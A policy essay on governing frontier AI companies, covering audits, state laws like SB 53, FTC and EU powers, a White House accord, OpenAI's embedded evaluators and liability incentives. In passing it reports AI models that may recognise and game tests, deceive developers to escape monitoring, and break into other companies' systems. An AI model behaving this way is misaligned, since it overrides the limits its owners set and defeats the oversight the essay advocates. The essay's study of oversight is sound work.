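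Access to normal operations may be more important for auditing AI than for auditing cars. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Repeating the same test would not reveal this, so auditors also need to see how the model behaves in ordinary use, including inside the company. Customers' privacy and the company's security are good reasons to control that access, but if a company refuses it altogether, the public has to rely on the laboratory test.

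The nuclear case suggests that an audit can be useful without full publication if a regulator with its own inspectors can read it. Publication matters more where no such regulator exists, though credit ratings show that readers also need some way to judge the auditor's work. At a minimum, the public could learn who chose the auditor, who paid it, what it was allowed to see, and whether it found a serious problem.

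Even an honest report may change little if the penalty for failure is small. With California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, a large AI company would have little to fear from an accurate report, much like a Gujarat plant slightly over the limit. Insurance could add pressure, as it does in nuclear power, but the nuclear insurer covers damage to its members' own plants, and federal law limits what those members owe to outsiders. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on outsiders, so an insurer would have reason to demand truthful audits of those risks only if AI companies were liable for the damage.

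## How could oversight of AI companies examine incentives directly?

To examine incentives directly, overseers have to inspect how a company makes decisions and pays its staff. An auditor can confirm that the company ran its safety tests without learning that the manager who approves releases loses a bonus if the launch is late. US law mostly concerns what companies say about safety, though an investigation into a misleading statement can go beyond the statement itself.

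### Laws about statements

California's Senate Bill 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it has followed its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

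The company still chooses what to promise on each of the ten subjects a framework must cover. Suppose one company writes that an independent laboratory will test every model, while another writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. If both release a model without outside testing, only the company that promised more has broken its framework. It can avoid breaking it again by adopting the other company's wording and giving a reason for the change.

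The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, even in a voluntary document. But it is better suited to lies than to changes of mind, since a company that sincerely promised a pause in 2025 and abandoned it in 2026 made no false statement in 2025. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also feared that the ban would encourage companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption reduces that danger but makes violations harder to prove.

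Legislators added the exemption while softening the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The maximum is now $1 million, and only the state attorney general can sue for it, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 13 minutes.

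Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines most such incidents by death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a model breaking into another company's systems without hurting anyone may not count. It would count if, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model had deceived its own developer to escape monitoring and this had materially raised catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of a problem that customers and staff never hear about. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

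New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version legislators passed in 2025 also prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have avoided that rule by promising less, but the governor negotiated a final version without it.

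The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deception in any industry. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. That would probably cover a company that advertised a safeguard it had switched off. A broken promise to halt internal research is a harder case, since few people choose a chatbot because of such a promise.

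CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios then reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC had announced no findings by early December. Subpoenas can require companies to hand over emails, launch plans and bonus schemes, so an inquiry that starts with a company's statements may also uncover its incentives.

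Regulators can go as far as changing who in a company is responsible for keeping its promises, as the FTC did with Facebook. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement, set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify its compliance. The change took seven years and a second offence, and an AI company may release dozens of models in that time.

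### Europe's power to look inside

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The Next Web put the maximum fine at 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' worth.

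Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to give the staff who assess severe risks enough independence, and suitable incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking. The Commission could therefore reasonably ask a signatory how it pays those staff and whether their objections have ever delayed a launch. But the code doesn't define a suitable incentive, and signing it is voluntary.

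The Commission's authority over internal testing is also uncertain. The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and Reuters reported on 4 December that formal investigations might begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the incidents are exempt as research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That argument fits the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If the argument succeeds, the Commission will have much less power over the stage of development when these break-ins happened.

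### The White House accord

For similar oversight, the American government has relied on the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, whose signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
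- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

The board committee comes closest to structural oversight because it gives auditors a way to bypass the managers responsible for a launch, but Mascellino's summary mentions no power to stop a release. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei considered the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

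The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is weaker, with the White House saying that each company "will aim" to have it meet by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

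These terms leave the companies a lot of control. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Each company also writes the standards that the auditor will check, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low standard. As Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have to hire them a month before the standards are due. That might let an auditor point out weaknesses early, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

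Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) added that without such rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could profit from stricter requirements, but evidence from other industries supports both complaints.

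### A standards body with members

A common standards body would at least stop each company from writing its own test. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed one led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

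FINRA's members fund it, but a broker generally can't deal with the public without joining, and FINRA can fine or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An AI standards body that companies could leave freely would have much less influence over them. A company that failed a test could resign, release its model and say the test was out of date.

Elon Musk proposed that rivals test one another's models, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. Rivals have the skill and a strong reason to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them. Few companies would willingly show an unreleased model to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would instead require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work.

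Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wanted standards for measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. The duty to fix problems would affect incentives most, because without it a company that fails a test can still release the model on schedule.

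### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, without a law requiring it, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. People with inside access to AI companies had earlier found gaps in monitoring that nobody could have seen from outside.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. OpenAI chose them and agreed a separate task with each. The organisations describe their terms in their announcements, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes several of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

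| Organisation | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
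| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its arrangement in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, takes no fee, though OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and office space. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse without a good explanation.

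Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public would therefore learn nothing from Transluce about a dangerous model before its release. However, the full report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

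Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) called Apollo's right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement. Readers will then know that a gap exists, but perhaps not whether it is serious.

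OpenAI's rules also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and delays before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. A fixed limit, such as the 90 days common in software security, would stop a company from using a slow repair to postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

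Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

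Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz gave a fair verdict. He welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but insisted that it fell short of what Altman had promised. As a pilot, the programme is a real improvement on testing a finished model from outside.

The four tasks concern models, tests and monitoring. None of their published descriptions includes finding out who approved a release despite an objection, or how that person's pay depended on the release date. An evaluator with access to staff and internal messages could investigate both with little extra work, but OpenAI has restricted those two kinds of access most.

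### Changing what a company stands to lose

Inspection changes behaviour only if a bad finding affects what the company gains or loses. Suppose a model is finished but its safeguards need six more weeks of work. If each week of delay costs the company $25 million, waiting for the safeguards would cost $150 million.

Liability could make an early release more expensive than that. Suppose releasing early adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cause $50 billion in damage. That adds $500 million in expected harm, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth only $20 billion can't pay more than $20 billion, so its expected payment is only $200 million. If courts made it pay in only half of such cases, the expected payment would fall to $100 million, and the early release would be profitable.

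The law on damage caused by autonomous models is unsettled. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California computer fraud law. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such uncertainty may make a careful company more cautious, while a reckless one may bet that no court will hold it responsible.

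Under ordinary negligence law, a court may also treat a company's own safety policy as evidence of what reasonable care requires. That gives lawyers another reason to write "may" instead of "will" in these policies. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the damage however careful it was, avoids this problem because the company gains nothing from a vaguer policy. But it could discourage companies from developing some valuable models, especially if they had to pay for harm that users caused deliberately.

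An insurer could reward good governance before any accident. If it charged $40 million a year to a company whose safety officer could veto a release, and $60 million to one without such an officer, a company would save $20 million a year by granting the veto. The insurer would want to verify that the veto was real. However, an insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of damage has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $50 billion.

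Fines scaled to turnover work better than fixed ones, but may still be too small. If the company in the example has a turnover of $5 billion, Europe's maximum fine is $150 million. That equals the cost of waiting, so the fine alone would deter the company only if it were certain to receive the maximum. The company could also avoid a fine for breaking a promise by rewriting the promise first. Rewriting the promise would not avoid a fine for releasing a model without adequate safeguards, but someone would have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

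Requiring companies to announce changes to their safety frameworks in advance would make rewriting them less useful. Under California's law, a company can weaken its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, by which time it may already have released the model. With four weeks' notice, the company in the example would still have to wait four weeks, so rewriting would save it only $50 million. With eight weeks' notice, it would be quicker to finish the safeguards.

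Companies might respond by constantly announcing possible changes so that they always had one available. A rule could require each notice to name the sentence and the model affected, and could cancel any notice the company did not use within a month. Urgent corrections would need an exception, but someone other than the company should decide what is urgent.

A company would lose less by waiting if its competitors had to wait too. If $100 million of the $150 million comes from customers who would switch to a competitor, a shared delay would cost the company only $50 million. The weak liability in the example, with its expected payment of $100 million, would then be enough to make the company wait.

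Such an agreement needs nearly all the serious competitors to join. The White House accord does not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, and its signatories have promised to meet and set standards, not to delay products together. Companies that agreed to hold back products could also violate American competition law. Congress could grant an exemption, or a regulator could impose the delay on everyone, which would also cover companies that refused to join.

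### One promise at two companies

A structural assessment would apply these questions together to a particular promise. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have both published the promise "We will not release a model until its safeguards pass our tests." Each has a finished model that has failed a test and needs six weeks to fix the problem, at a cost of $25 million a week. A notice period prevents both from changing the promise in time.

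| Question | Evidence to inspect | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can say no? | Written decision rights, and records of who approved past releases | A safety team advises the chief executive | A safety officer must sign, and only the board can overrule her, in writing |
| Has a "no" ever moved a date? | Planned and actual launch dates, set beside test results | Never in eight releases, though two models failed a test | Twice in eight releases, by 9 and 24 days |
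| Whose pay depends on the launch? | Bonus plans, promotion rules and dates of share sales | Managers and testers lose bonuses if the launch slips past the quarter | Testers' pay ignores launch dates, and executives' bonuses depend on three-year results |
| What does a breach cost? | Laws, customer contracts and insurance policies | A $1 million fine and $200 million in lost reputation | The same, plus $300 million in refunds that its contracts promise |
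| Who would find out? | The auditor's contract, system access logs and reporting channels | A few managers, with a 10% chance that outsiders can prove it | An auditor who receives every test result, with an 80% chance of proof |

Alder would lose $201 million if outsiders proved a breach, but the chance of that is only 10%, so its expected cost is about $20 million. Waiting costs $150 million, so Alder has a strong reason to release the model. Birch would lose $501 million, and the chance is 80%, so its expected cost is about $401 million and it has a strong reason to wait. An assessment that compared only the two companies' policies would rate them the same.

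The example also suggests that giving an auditor access would help Alder most. If Alder gave an auditor the same access that Birch gives its own, Alder's expected cost of a breach would rise to about $161 million, just enough to make waiting cheaper. If Birch lost its auditor and its chance of exposure fell to 10%, its expected cost would fall to about $50 million, too little to make waiting cheaper even with its refund clause. In this case the chance of discovery matters more than the size of the penalty, though different figures could reverse that.

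Individual pay can still lead managers to act against the company's interest. Suppose an Alder manager loses $300,000 if the launch slips and nothing if the company later pays for a breach. With the auditor in place, the company would do better to wait, but the manager would still do better to release. An average score across the five questions would hide such problems, because one bad answer can undo the benefit of several good ones. For instance, Birch's safety officer may not know to use her veto if managers can keep a failed test from her.

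Outsiders can already answer some of these questions about real companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance documents describe who may formally stop a release, and the law sets out the official penalties. Listed companies also have to disclose how they pay their top executives, but not how they pay their testers. It is much harder to establish whether an objection has ever delayed a release. Duball mentions company emails, obtained by the New York Times, that showed OpenAI staff raising security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in while executives called for faster testing. An assessor would need routine access to records like these, including records of objections that succeeded.

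Who would find out depends partly on whether staff dare to speak, and whistleblower laws protect only some of them. In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers exposed the danger of self-policing. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an assessor could survey the remaining employees anonymously to find out whether the dismissals have made them less willing to talk to evaluators.

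### Gaming, capture and cost

Companies would learn to give the answers assessors want. If a company knew that an assessor would count delayed launches, it could set an unrealistically early date, miss it and credit the delay to its safety team. Assessors can make this harder by using records that people created for another purpose, such as dates promised to large customers, bookings of computing power or forecasts sent to investors. Misleading all of those people to get a better safety assessment is expensive. Assessors could also vary which releases they examine closely and avoid publishing an exact scoring formula, though a company might reasonably resent the extra discretion this would give them.

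Evaluators can lose their independence without taking a fee. Transluce receives no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. A company may also want to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is reassuring about Goodfire, but an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong incentive to assess the company favorably. A regulator could assign and pay evaluators centrally, as in Gujarat's reform, and could also forbid a company to buy an evaluator or hire its staff for some years after an assessment.

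Secrecy limits structural assessments less than technical ones, because naming the person who can delay a launch will not help a thief the way describing a model's defences might. Bonus plans and future release dates are commercially sensitive, but an assessor could read them privately and publish a conclusion, for example, that testers lose pay when a launch slips. Old launch dates could become public after a year, when rivals can do little with them.

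Nobody can observe an executive's motives directly, but assessors can examine what would happen to someone who objected. Because this approach leaves out motives, it can misjudge a company in the short run. A sincere chief executive may delay a dangerous model even though the company's structure encourages her to release it, and a company with a strong written veto may give that power to someone who never uses it. Assessors should therefore compare their findings with what the company did, and repeat the assessment when its leaders change.

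Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. Desai warned that expensive assessments could exclude them. If an assessment costs $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of it, while a company with $10 million spends 20%. Large companies might welcome a requirement that burdened their smaller rivals more. California's $500 million revenue threshold avoids most of this problem but would miss a small company with a very dangerous model. A regulator could instead base the depth of an assessment on what the model can do, and help small developers pay for it. Some evidence is also cheap to provide. A company with 40 employees could list in a few pages who may stop a release, how it pays them and which launches they have delayed, and let an assessor check a sample of the records.
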